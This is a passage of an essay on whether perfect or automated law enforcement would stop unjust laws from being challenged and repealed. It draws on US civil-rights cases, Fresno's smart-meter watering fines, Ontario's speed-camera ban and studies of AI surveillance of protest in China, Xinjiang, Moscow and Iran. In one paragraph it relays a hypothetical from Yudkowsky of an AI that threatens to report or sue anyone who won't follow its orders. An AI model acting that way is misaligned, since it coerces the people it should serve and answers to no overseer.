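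Making one law impossible to break would be far from enough to rule out civil disobedience. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. If the government had kept its draft records only on computers, he would have had no card to burn, but he could have blocked the courthouse door. Rawls allowed protesters to break a different law from the one they opposed, such as a trespass law. Perfect prevention would rule out civil disobedience completely only if it also covered trespass, obstruction and the other offences that protesters use as substitutes.

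### Getting the law into court

Rich points out that several well-known American rulings against unjust laws began with a conviction. Virginia banned marriage between white and black people, and in 1958 police arrested Mildred and Richard Loving for breaking that law. A judge suspended their prison sentences on condition that they left the state for 25 years. They appealed, and in 1967 the Supreme Court struck down the ban. If Virginia had punished every couple who broke the law, many more would have had grounds to appeal.

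Weak enforcement can protect a bad law from the courts. Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives since 1879 but almost never prosecuted anyone. In 1961 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the ban by married couples and a doctor, largely because they faced no real threat of prosecution. Estelle Griswold and the same doctor, Lee Buxton, then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven and gave advice until the police arrested them. A court fined them $100 each, and they won their appeal to the Supreme Court in 1965. If Connecticut had punished every breach, the couples could probably have got a ruling on the ban in 1961 without anyone opening a clinic.

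Human enforcement has already produced what Kolt fears, punishment before a challenge is properly heard. In April 1963, an Alabama court ordered King and other ministers not to march in Birmingham, and they marched anyway. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld their jail sentences for contempt without deciding whether the order was constitutional, ruling that they should have asked a court to lift it before disobeying it. Two years later, after King had served his sentence, the Court overturned another minister's conviction for the same march because the city's permit law was unconstitutional.

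Five days in jail did not stop King, but a faster system could do more harm. Someone who loses their job, driving licence and money for a lawyer within a day of breaking a law may never get to challenge it in court. Lawmakers can prevent this, whatever technology they use, by making the penalty wait for the appeal.

If AI prevents every violation of a law, there is no defendant to challenge that law in court. Custers argues that people often don't notice when technology is steering them, and those who do may think a challenge is hopeless or not know whom to sue. But prevention can still lead to a lawsuit if someone visibly refuses a request. Andrea Perez and Sylvester Davis broke no law when they applied to marry in Los Angeles. The county clerk refused them a licence because California banned interracial marriages like theirs, so they sued, and in 1948 the state's highest court struck down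 the ban.

Clerks, locks and fences prevented illegal acts long before computers did. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* accepts that law is changing in important ways but warns against exaggerating how conceptually new the change is. Perez and Davis knew that someone had refused them and who it was, information that software doesn't automatically provide.

### Juries and officials who won't apply the law

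In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries who thought this too harsh often valued the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were really worth. Their leniency eventually became an argument for reform. In 1830 bankers, who were victims of forgery, petitioned Parliament to end the death penalty for it. Juries were so reluctant to convict that the bankers thought a milder law would protect them better. Parliament abolished the death penalty for most forgeries two years later.

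Officials can also help change a law by quietly declining to enforce it. According to Custers, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and a large number later repealed them. The lack of enforcement may not have caused the repeals, since declining religious belief could explain both. It may even delay repeal, because few people are angry about a law that isn't enforced.

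Perfect punishment and perfect prevention both rule out non-enforcement by definition, since neither leaves anyone who could spare the offender. Partial automation can still allow it. For example, a government could automate detection but require a jury to convict before anyone is sentenced. Thomas (2024) connects non-enforcement to an old dispute among legal philosophers about whether a deeply unjust law counts as law at all. The practical issue behind the dispute is what an official should do when told to apply such a law, so the dispute has little practical importance if no official is involved.

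### Who should be free to depart from the law?

Custers would preserve this leniency by leaving the choice with officials. He rejects a citizen's right to break the law as a contradiction in terms, because rules are pointless if people can choose which ones to follow. If there were any such right, he thinks it should be a right of enforcement officers not to enforce. They would apply the law by default and have to explain each departure, and technology could record these departures to keep them consistent.

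This would work reasonably well with honest officers, but it would give corrupt officials the power that makes total detection dangerous. The mayor of the imaginary town with a million recorded breaches could spare friends and write a respectable explanation each time. Custers's record would help only if the mayor's opponents could read it and it listed the people officers had punished as well as those they had let off.

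Timo Rademacher, a German legal scholar cited by Custers, has proposed a "right to violate the law" as a limit on technology that forces people to comply. He finds the existing legal objections weak. German courts have worried that surveillance frightens people out of lawful behaviour and sweeps in many innocent people, but the evidence that it frightens people is thin, and more precise AI would affect fewer innocent people. Rademacher therefore wants an argument that would still apply to a system that made no mistakes. Germany's Constitutional Court came close to one in a December 2018 ruling on automatic number-plate checks, when it suggested that members of a free society should not constantly have to account for their own good conduct.

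An advantage of Rademacher's approach is that it doesn't depend on a kind official, since a court could apply it against the government. But the court would still have to decide which laws people have a right to remain able to break. Few judges would extend that right to laws against murder, and a judge who could reliably identify unjust laws might strike them down instead. The right would therefore be most useful for laws whose injustice is still in dispute.

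### Laws that changed without anyone breaking them

In 1893 the men of Colorado voted in a referendum to let women vote. Women had been voting in neighbouring Wyoming since 1870, so Colorado's voters could see how it had worked there without breaking any law. This weakens the suggestion in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that perfect enforcement might have kept women from voting forever. The ban on women voting was already enforced almost perfectly, because election officials could refuse to give women a ballot. A few American women did vote illegally, and some British campaigners broke windows and set fires, but elsewhere the change owed much to lawful petitions and the example of other places.

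Experts can also change a law before a mass movement exists. In 1961 Illinois became the first American state to repeal its sodomy law, as part of a general revision of its criminal code based on a model drafted by a national body of lawyers. Gay people had little public influence there at the time. The lawyers doubted that the criminal law should cover private sex between consenting adults, and they could reach that view from principle.

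Marlinspike's own example of same-sex marriage only partly shows that changing a law depends on people being able to break it. A same-sex couple in Minnesota could not really break the ban, because a clerk would refuse the licence and any ceremony had no legal effect. Couples in many states applied for licences, were refused, sued and eventually won. But they had built their lives together while sodomy was still a crime in many of those states, and breaking that law made it possible to challenge the marriage ban.

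Evidence from elsewhere also has limits, because it requires a place that has tried the alternative and is similar enough to be convincing. If enforcement were perfect everywhere, the first place to change its law would have to do so based on argument alone, as Illinois did. That would be slower, but clearly possible.

### Lawbreaking in defence of injustice

People who break laws for political reasons are not always right. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but white officials across the South resisted for years. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, until President Eisenhower sent the army to escort them in. In the 1963-64 school year, only about one black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Black children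 in the South needed stricter enforcement of the ruling, and officials' ability to defy it hurt them.

Juries can also acquit out of prejudice. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a black 14-year-old. The men admitted the killing to a magazine a few months later. Privacy protected violent husbands as well as gay couples, because for much of the twentieth century American police treated many assaults on wives as private matters.

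Leaving people room to break laws therefore has victims, and a fair assessment has to count them. Ordinary crime is also far more common than principled disobedience, so that room mostly protects people who aren't acting on principle. A government could address this by enforcing laws against violence very strictly while leaving more room to break laws against conduct that harms nobody else. But a government decides for itself which of its laws prevent harm, and segregationists didn't think they were harming anyone.

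### When is it right to make a crime impossible?

Rich offers a way to decide case by case, and applies it to the American programme to develop a sensor that stops a drunk person from driving. The sensor would measure alcohol through the driver's breath or skin. In 2009, crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States, almost a third of all road deaths. In 2010, police made more than 1.4 million drink-driving arrests.

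Rich looks for three warning signs in a law that a preventive device would enforce: the conduct is too minor to be a crime, the law only protects people from themselves, or the constitution protects the conduct. Drink-driving laws mostly avoid these problems. They exist mainly to protect other people, nobody has a constitutional right to drive drunk, and the harm is severe, although drivers just over the alcohol limit cause far fewer deaths than those well above it. Seatbelt laws raise more concern because they mainly protect the person who would break them. In the 1970s, regulators briefly required cars that wouldn't start until the driver had buckled up, but a public outcry led Congress to forbid the requirement.

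Rich also notes that the device could stop a man who has had a few drinks from driving his pregnant wife to hospital when nobody else can. An emergency override would help him, but other drunk drivers would use it too, while their judgement is poor. The sensor would also produce data that insurers, employers and police would want. Rich warns that once the public gets used to one narrow device, it may examine the next one less carefully.

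He asks whether the law might be unjust and whether people would still be able to challenge it. Drink-driving laws do not seem fundamentally unjust to him in the way that bans on interracial marriage were, though he concedes that stopping critics of these laws from driving drunk removes one way to challenge them. He would be much more cautious about laws that restrict speech or protest, and says that preventive devices should not substantially hinder political protest.

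Prevention has an advantage over punishment when officials are corrupt. As Rich notes, a device that stops everyone leaves no offenders for prosecutors to choose among, and it collects no fines. A vindictive mayor could not use speeding tickets to punish a critic whose car was unable to speed. This advantage disappears if the mayor can decide whose car has the device, so it depends on either having no exemptions or making the list of them public.

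In 2021 Congress told regulators to write a standard requiring new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. The regulators missed the 2024 deadline. Rich's test supports the idea in principle, if the sensor is accurate and doesn't share its data.

### The laws that depend most on being broken

Unjust laws are easiest to change without anyone breaking them when they openly burden many voters and when voters can see a better rule working nearby. A law is harder to change this way if it bans a practice that people would need to see before they could accept it, and if the ban is so old and widespread that nobody has experienced the practice legally. Sodomy laws in 1950 came close to meeting both conditions, so Marlinspike's example of them is stronger than his claim about marijuana, which had been legal within living memory when the campaigns to legalise it began.

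The worst cases are laws whose victims have no vote. Custers gives the example of apartheid South Africa, where both the rules and the procedures for changing them were unfair. Black South Africans couldn't vote the government out, so they had to put pressure on it in other ways. In 1952, more than 8,000 people went to jail in a campaign of deliberately breaking apartheid laws. The government responded with harsher penalties and kept the laws.

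Quieter lawbreaking may have achieved more. South Africa's pass laws required black people to carry documents and barred most of them from living in cities without permission. Millions moved to the cities anyway for work. Police arrested enormous numbers of them every year but never controlled the migration. The government repealed the pass laws in 1986, partly because enforcement had failed and partly under pressure from protest, foreign sanctions and employers who wanted a settled workforce.

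Those migrants made the law unworkable by breaking it in larger numbers than the police could handle, though few of them were trying to change it or appeal to anybody's conscience. Cheap automated enforcement is designed to remove that limit on police capacity. Without an arrest, a pass system with facial recognition could have stopped a worker from being paid, renting a home or buying a train ticket. Black workers would still have had the power to strike, because the mines and factories needed them.

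## Would strict enforcement get bad laws repealed sooner?

South Africa gave up its pass laws partly because it couldn't enforce them. An older, opposing argument is that a bad law will be repealed sooner if the authorities enforce it fully. President Ulysses Grant made it in his first inaugural address, on 4 March 1869. He promised to carry out every law whether or not he approved of it, and said he knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution" (text published by Salem Press). His predecessor, Andrew Johnson, had tried to obstruct laws he disliked, according to Milestone Documents' *Ulysses S. Grant*.

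A bad law can last for decades if officials rarely apply it, because it affects few voters. Van Doren explains that this suits politicians because activists get the strict law they asked for, while the more numerous moderate voters carry on as before. Politicians could no longer satisfy both groups under full enforcement, because every moderate voter who broke the law would be punished and have a reason to want it changed.

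In Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, the lawyer Steven Foster gives a modern version of this argument. He presents it as the best case for perfect enforcement, which he rejects partly because it would also force people to obey unjust laws more strictly. He imagines speed cameras on every corner that catch drivers going one mile per hour over the limit, and expects the complaints to make politicians raise the limit. In this best case, similar pressure would remove other outdated or overbroad laws, until the legal code was good enough for machines to enforce on everybody.

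Prohibition fits Grant's argument fairly well. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum penalty for a first liquor offence to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the country repealed the ban less than five years later. The Depression also helped, because governments wanted tax revenue from alcohol.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, doubts that strict enforcement would get people to repeal bad laws. In a January post, Yudkowsky (2024) imagined an AI that reads the entire legal code, which no human can know or obey, and threatens to report or sue anyone who won't follow its orders. Someone answered that this would be good overall, because people would then simplify the law until it no longer made everyone a criminal. AIPressRoom's *AI Might Actually Enforce All Our Stupid Laws, Expert Warns* quotes Yudkowsky's reply: "if humanity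 was capable of doing that we'd have done it already".

This argument doesn't adequately answer Grant. Legislatures have had little reason to simplify laws whose effects few people feel, so their past failure to do so is weak evidence of what they would do if millions of voters were paying fines. Yudkowsky's scenario does raise a different problem, which is that anyone who uses the law as a threat, whether an AI or a corrupt official, doesn't need to enforce it on everyone. Most of the people threatened will give in quietly, and other voters will have no penalties of their own to be angry about.

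### Fresno's water meters

The best test of Grant's argument so far comes from lawn-watering rules in Fresno, California. Since the mid-1990s the city had limited summer watering to three nights a week. Five part-time inspectors issued 3,113 fines in 2016. That summer 68 per cent of households broke the rule at least once, but the city penalised only 0.4 per cent of violations. Smart meters on every single-family home already reported water use every fifteen minutes.

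*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team of economists and the city tried using the meters to enforce the rule from July to September 2018. They randomly divided 88,905 households into twelve groups, according to their earlier abstract, *Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection*. Inspectors continued to enforce the rule for some groups, while the others came under automated enforcement. Meter readings don't show whether water went to a sprinkler or a shower, so the city presumed that a household was watering outdoors if it used more than 300, 500 or 700 gallons in a banned hour, depending on its group.

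The twelve groups combined these four kinds of enforcement with three levels of fine. At the full rate, a household got a warning in its first month with a violation, a $50 fine in the second and a $100 fine in the third. Other households faced half or a quarter of those amounts. The city wrote to tell each household which rules applied to it.

| | Inspectors, full fines | Smart meters |
|---|---|---|
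| Households warned during the pilot | 2% | 36% |
| Households fined during the pilot | 0.1% | 14% |
| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Households complaining in a given month | 0.12% | 0.9% |

Automated enforcement cut violations by 17 per cent and summer water use by about 3 per cent. Browne and colleagues report that it raised complaints by 1,102 per cent, although the monthly figures in their main results imply a rise of about 640 per cent. By those monthly figures, fewer than one household in a hundred complained in an average month.

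Even though the meters caught every breach above the threshold, almost half of the households policed this way still had a violation each month. The pilot therefore increased punishment far more than obedience. A permanent programme might do better, since many people set their sprinkler timers at the start of summer and may not have bothered to reset them for a three-month trial. Still, fines alone are unlikely to eliminate nine-tenths of the breaches in the imaginary town.

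Smaller fines made little difference to water use, violations or complaints. In Becker's theory, halving a fine should weaken deterrence as much as halving the chance of paying it, but in Fresno only the change in detection had a clear effect. The fines may have been hard to notice, because the city charged them in only two of the three months and added them to the following month's water bill. But if the result holds elsewhere, governments can't make total enforcement popular just by lowering fines. Raising the threshold reduced calls but also saved less water.

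Wealthy households and heavy water users were the most likely to call. Of the 1,370 complaints the city's phone staff logged over the three months, 176 were about filling, draining or using a pool, pond or spa. Other callers said their meters were faulty or objected to the use of their data.

### What the council repealed

In October 2018 the city put all its customers under automated enforcement. According to a city staff report, *Actions related to updating water conservation measures* (Burns, 2019), so many people called that the water conservation programme suspended its field services and moved those staff to the phones. Customers still couldn't get through and grew angrier. On 1 November, after a month of citywide automated fining, the council halted fines based on meter readings (Burns, 2019). It also cancelled those issued since 1 October, according to The Business Journal (2018).

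Garry Bredefeld, who co-sponsored the decision, said his constituents questioned the fairness of the violations and couldn't get a timely explanation from City Hall. Some of the anger was therefore about City Hall's slow phone service, and the programme might have lasted longer with more people answering calls. Other council members worried about "Big Brother" policies.

The following April the council changed the rules. According to Browne and colleagues, it lowered the maximum fine from $200 to $100, raised the threshold from 300 to 400 gallons an hour, allowed more hours of watering and barred fines based on meter readings. It also gave each household one violation day a month without penalty, according to KFSN's *Fresno's watering rules are changing* (2019). But the council kept the summer limit of three watering days a week, and inspectors could still fine people for breaking it.

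Fresno's voters therefore got part of the law repealed, but the main change was the end of automated enforcement. City staff had planned to ask for automated fines again in May 2020 but put it off because of the pandemic. In October 2024 they asked the council to restore the fines. Burns (2024), again the author of the request and using the same title, warned that without such fines the city had "no effective mechanism" to enforce its water rules. The council tabled the request in October and again in December, when Burns resubmitted it.

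Van Doren's account of the bargain suggests why politicians would give up automated enforcement before repealing the law. Ending the automated fines satisfied the households that had paid them. Repealing the watering limit would have pleased those households too, but it would have antagonised conservationists and the state of California, which had required cities to save water. The council therefore had good reason to go back to a strict rule that it rarely enforced.

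This outcome could suit a corrupt official, because a backlash against punishing every violation can leave in place the system that detects every violation. Fresno's meters can still record when each household uses water, even though the council won't allow fines based on the readings. An official with a grudge and access to the data would know when to send an inspector to a critic's house. Nothing suggests that anyone in Fresno has done this.

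### Ontario's speed cameras

In Foster's steel-man argument, speed cameras would lead politicians to raise speed limits. The Canadian province of Ontario instead kept its limits and banned municipal speed cameras. The provincial government introduced the ban on 20 October 2025, and the legislature passed it 69 to 41 ten days later after limited debate and consultation, according to CP24's *Ford government passes bill banning municipal speed cameras in Ontario* (2025). The premier, Doug Ford, had called the cameras "a cash grab".

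The ban was part of an 11-schedule bill that also changed laws on clean water and endangered species. Jennifer French, the opposition's transport critic, complained that the bill "attacks safety cameras in our community" (Hansard, 2025).

Ontario's municipalities have been unable to issue speeding penalties from their own cameras since 14 November 2025, according to the Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures*. The City of Mississauga, which was ending its own programme, reminded drivers in its notice *Just because there are no speed cameras* (2025) that they still had to obey the speed limits. The province left red-light cameras alone, according to *The End of ASE* by AMCTO, a body representing municipal managers.

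The cameras probably made roads safer. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson et al., 2010) reviewed 35 studies from several countries. Every study that counted crashes found fewer near cameras, although the quality of the research was moderate at best. In Toronto, researchers led by the Hospital for Sick Children reported in 2025 that the share of drivers speeding in school zones fell by 45 per cent when cameras were in use. In a survey that year by the motoring club CAA, about three-quarters of Ontario drivers supported the cameras.

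An enforcement system can be abolished even when most people support it, because the people it annoys are more likely to notice its effects than the people it helps. A driver remembers getting a ticket, but a child never finds out that a car would otherwise have hit them. Opponents of a law can therefore be more vocal than its beneficiaries, whether the law is good or bad.

Voters have also removed cameras that seem to have done little good. Houston's voters banned red-light cameras in a 2010 referendum. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, found that side-impact crashes became more common after the ban and other crashes became less common, with no clear change in total accidents or injuries. On this evidence, the cameras Ontario banned were more useful than the red-light cameras it kept.

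Grant's own presidency is another reason to be cautious about his argument. He enforced federal laws that protected black voters in the South, and in 1871 he used troops against the Ku Klux Klan in South Carolina. Many white Southerners hated those laws, and Congress repealed most of the federal election laws in 1894, long after enforcement had weakened. Strict enforcement angers the people it restrains, who in this case were trying to stop others from voting.

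Ontario also set up a $210 million road safety fund to replace the cameras, according to The Safety Mag's *Municipal speed cameras banned in Ontario*. The fund is for measures such as speed bumps and roundabouts, and for targeted police enforcement, which brings back officers' discretion over which drivers to stop.

### When a backlash works

In both Fresno and Ontario, the penalties fell on a large number of voters, who could see them because a fine came with a letter or ticket that named the offence. People could complain without much fear of retaliation by the authorities, and the politicians who received the complaints had to win elections.

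A law that burdens few people produces few complaints, however unjust it is. People who can't see a penalty, or don't know which rule caused it, have nothing specific to complain about. If complaining is dangerous, politicians won't hear from everyone the law harms. And a ruler who can't lose office may ignore complaints, although China's reversal of its Covid rules after protests in 2022 suggests that public pressure can sometimes work without elections.

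Easy detection can make complaining more dangerous. A Fresno resident who called the water department risked little more than a long wait on the phone, but in the imaginary town, the mayor could look up anyone who called to dispute one fine.

### Laws that burden a minority

Fresno's figures give a rough idea of how much the number of people affected matters. The metered households produced about one extra complaint for every six households fined. At that rate, a law that led the city to fine only one household in 200, or about 570 households, would produce perhaps 95 extra complaints over a summer. The phone staff could handle about one call a day, and the council might never hear about the problem.

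The calculation also assumes that other people are indifferent, but if the minority is unpopular, many voters may be glad to see the law enforced. Perfect enforcement of sodomy laws in 1950 would have meant punishing many more gay men, and any who complained publicly would have risked their jobs and their families' support. Politicians would have had little to gain by listening. So the laws whose repeal most depended on people first breaking them are among those that strict enforcement is least likely to get repealed.

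Strict enforcement against a minority has sometimes turned other people against a law. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. In 1854 troops marched a captured man through Boston, past a crowd of tens of thousands, to a ship bound for Virginia. Many white residents who had put up with the law were appalled, and the next year Massachusetts passed its own law to obstruct the federal act.

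The man had no vote, so the backlash depended on voters who saw what was happening and cared about it. Even so, Congress didn't repeal the act until 1864, during the Civil War.

### A controller who exempts the people who complain

Grant's argument about repeal depends on the point he made just before it in his inaugural address, that laws should "govern all alike." Strict enforcement pressures politicians only if it reaches the people they listen to, and a corrupt controller can make sure it doesn't.

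Suppose a fifth of a city's households make half of its complaints. A controller who quietly exempted that fifth would halve the complaints while still fining the other four-fifths. In Fresno, wealthy households and heavy users called most often, which suggests whom a controller would exempt first. Fresno's system also applied different thresholds to different households during the pilot: 300, 500 and 700 gallons an hour. A controller could therefore give influential households a higher threshold instead of publishing an exemption list. Fresno's residents knew about the differences because the city had told them, and some called to object.

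Exemptions can also look reasonable. In 2019 Fresno's staff proposed letting the utilities director approve yearly exemptions from the watering schedule for properties that applied and had at least two acres of lawn or landscaping. This was probably meant for places like parks, since the 2024 proposal referred to schools and parks instead. But a similar clause elsewhere could cover a donor's estate, and the official who approved the exemption could defend it by saying that so much grass is hard to water in three nights.

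A controller could use Fresno's method to find out how much enforcement people will tolerate. According to Burns, the city ran the pilot to find the version that best balanced compliance, water savings and customer feedback, which is a sensible aim for an honest government. A corrupt one could run the same experiment to learn which households complain and at what threshold, then keep enforcement just below the level that would force the council to act.

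## What has AI surveillance done to protest and opposition so far?

A government that fears protests more than elections can respond to complaints by making it harder for people to organise. Most of the evidence on whether AI helps with this comes from China, where local governments publish their contracts for surveillance equipment. Researchers have compared these contracts with records of protests and arrests, and their results suggest that facial recognition reduces unrest but falls well short of ending it.

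### Facial recognition and the weather

Police buy more facial recognition where there are more protests, so simply comparing cities would make the technology appear to cause unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used the weather to avoid this problem.

They gathered 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, along with almost three million government contracts. They first checked whether unrest leads police to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between a province and a county) was one standard deviation higher, the police there bought 0.20 standard deviations more of it in the next quarter, or roughly one extra contract for every 27 extra incidents.

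Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the police's AI purchases reduced unrest. They used local weather to predict unrest in each prefecture, because some weather makes people more likely to protest, especially when others are already protesting elsewhere in the country. Good protest weather raised unrest less where the police had more AI. In prefectures with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same improvement raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less.

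Where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, the effect of the weather on protest fell by more than half. Cameras alone had no measurable effect. Facial recognition that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no clear difference, so the drop probably didn't occur only because richer or better-run cities are calmer. Police forces that bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later and put more of their recruits in desk jobs, which fits Tokson's prediction that automated policing will need fewer officers.

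The main estimate is fairly weak statistically. In its basic version it is significant at the 10 per cent level but not the usual 5 per cent level, though it reaches 5 per cent with more controls. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a city owns isn't random, so some other feature of cities with more AI could explain part of the result. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

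They also found that police contracts helped the suppliers. Companies that won a contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. A local government that signs these contracts because it fears protest can therefore help fund products that police in other countries buy.

### More prisoners and fewer hospital beds

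In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) offers a theory of how rulers use the information they get from surveillance. A dictator faces a few radicals, who might organise a revolt, and many moderates, who might join one. If he can't tell them apart, he has to keep the moderates content with benefits for everybody, such as clinics and pensions. Once he can identify the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

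Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system whose first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted their local police, who sent officers to stop them. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005 and some 280 had not. Afterwards, counties in the prefectures that had finished spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than counties in the others, allowing for earlier differences. Xu's most cautious method puts the difference at 3.6 per cent.

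The second phase added street cameras in around 660 pilot counties and districts. Xu counted political prisoners from a US congressional commission's database, which lists 4,531 usable detentions between 2006 and 2017. The average county detained 0.13 people a year, and the cameras nearly doubled that by adding about 0.1, but this is only about 60 extra known detentions a year across all the pilot counties. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, and counties with the cameras had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than a comparison with other counties would predict.

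Both measures of repression are rough, because police budgets also pay for catching burglars and the prisoner database includes only the cases that human rights groups heard about. But the results are consistent with the theory, and they suggest a harm that people seldom mention in this debate. A ruler who can find the organisers has less reason to make concessions to anybody else, so surveillance may hurt people who never protest and have nothing to hide.

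The effect may also fade. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that the remaining ones had learned to hide, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that everyday obedience in China similarly rises under surveillance, then weakens as people get used to it.

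### Cameras still need people

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, compares the locations of 136,330 protests in China with those of surveillance cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were dense. Camera density alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, but some protests seem to have moved a few streets away.

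This agrees with Beraja and colleagues that cameras do little unless software can identify the people they film, probably because police who can identify an organiser can visit them before the protest. Someone still has to make the visit, and Chinese cities employ many neighbourhood agents for this. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that having more of these agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not. The agents reassure some residents and threaten others. In many neighbourhoods, agents start each month with ten points and can lose up to five for failing to settle a complaint or prevent a protest.

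Agents can also shirk, and technology helps their bosses catch them. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes sociologist Han Zhang's study of 51,611 government contracts, many of them for tools that monitor the agents themselves. Agents must carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities that introduced this kind of monitoring had significantly fewer protests. If Zhang is right, a ruler can weaken the check that reluctant officers provide without replacing them with obedient machines, because tracking makes it harder for officers to work slowly.

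### Have protests in China fallen?

Public dissent in China kept rising while the government built one of the most sophisticated surveillance systems in the world, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. The figures on dissent come from the China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House project that searches Chinese social media for protests. Its count for the first 11 months of 2025 was 48 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to a Sky News analysis reported by Tibetan Review.

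The rise in recorded protests has since reversed. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) lists 846 protests from April to June 2026, 45 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The government also censored much more heavily in 2026, so there may have been fewer protests or just fewer surviving videos of them. Even before that, Freedom House found that two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had disappeared.

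Neither number is strong evidence of whether surveillance works. Protests can rise despite effective surveillance if grievances rise faster, and many of these protests were about unpaid wages in a slowing economy. Most of them also don't threaten the government, which may worry less about a crowd of builders demanding their pay than about five people starting a political party.

Protest has also continued elsewhere, with some form of unrest in more than 70 countries in 2025 (Mantoiu, 2026, *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026*). *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) found that surveillance had changed who protests and how in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia. People hide their faces and gather in smaller groups, and those with more to lose tend to stay at home.

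### Xinjiang: crude rules and mass detention

Averages across Chinese cities are weak evidence about the places where governments have pushed surveillance furthest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems, including Flock's license plate readers, Israel's Lavender system for choosing military targets, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that police use in China's Xinjiang region.

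The Xinjiang platform gathers medical, biometric, electricity, location and phone data on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. It also takes in records from second-hand car databases, and officials can note a person's donations to a mosque. Some cameras connected to it run software designed to pick out Uyghur faces.

Sania and colleagues report that simple rules determined whom to detain in Xinjiang, despite the large amount of data collected. Carrozza and colleagues do mention AI-driven risk scoring there, but advanced AI may have mattered more for collecting the data than for deciding what to do with it. According to an official bulletin leaked in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training" camps and placed 706 in criminal detention.

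The detentions still needed camps, guards, checkpoints and officials going from house to house. Governments have carried out mass roundups without computers. In February 1944, for example, Soviet troops deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush in about a week. The platform probably let officials sort a much larger population and keep watching the people they left at home.

Xinjiang is the clearest case so far of near-total detection entrenching an unjust policy. It also shows that a government doesn't need very good AI for this if it doesn't care how many innocent people it locks up.

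### Moscow: arrests before the holidays

Sania and colleagues write that Sfera, the face recognition system in Moscow's metro, began as a modernisation project to streamline payments, and that the authorities later used it against protesters. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Some residents who had joined earlier demonstrations reported that police arrested them pre-emptively, shortly before major holidays.

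Russian police used face recognition to look for particular people whose faces they already had, a task it does well. In one of the first such cases, in 2019, they used it to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had ridden the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights, but Russia had already left the court's system. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and the security services from its restrictions.

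Police in Russia have detained far fewer protesters through facial recognition than through ordinary policing. Human rights monitors counted more than 19,000 detentions over anti-war protests in 2022, and police made most of them by seizing people in the street. Long prison sentences for criticising the war also kept people at home. But Sfera, Moscow's facial recognition system, let police detain experienced protesters before they could demonstrate, rather than after a protest had begun. This may have prevented some demonstrations, though there is no way to count them.

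Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck is the only one that officials are known to have formally dismantled. It was meant to find welfare fraud, and the city dropped it after audits showed that it wrongly flagged more applicants without Dutch citizenship. The researchers found similar dangerous features in democracies and dictatorships, such as police access to records that other agencies had collected for other purposes. But they looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later research, so the study doesn't show that the risks are equal. In Amsterdam, for example, auditors could publish their findings and the council could act on them.

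### Iran: seeing every headscarf

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. The authorities suppressed the protests by force. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who broke the rule. They sent warnings by text message and impounded cars in which women had ridden with their hair uncovered.

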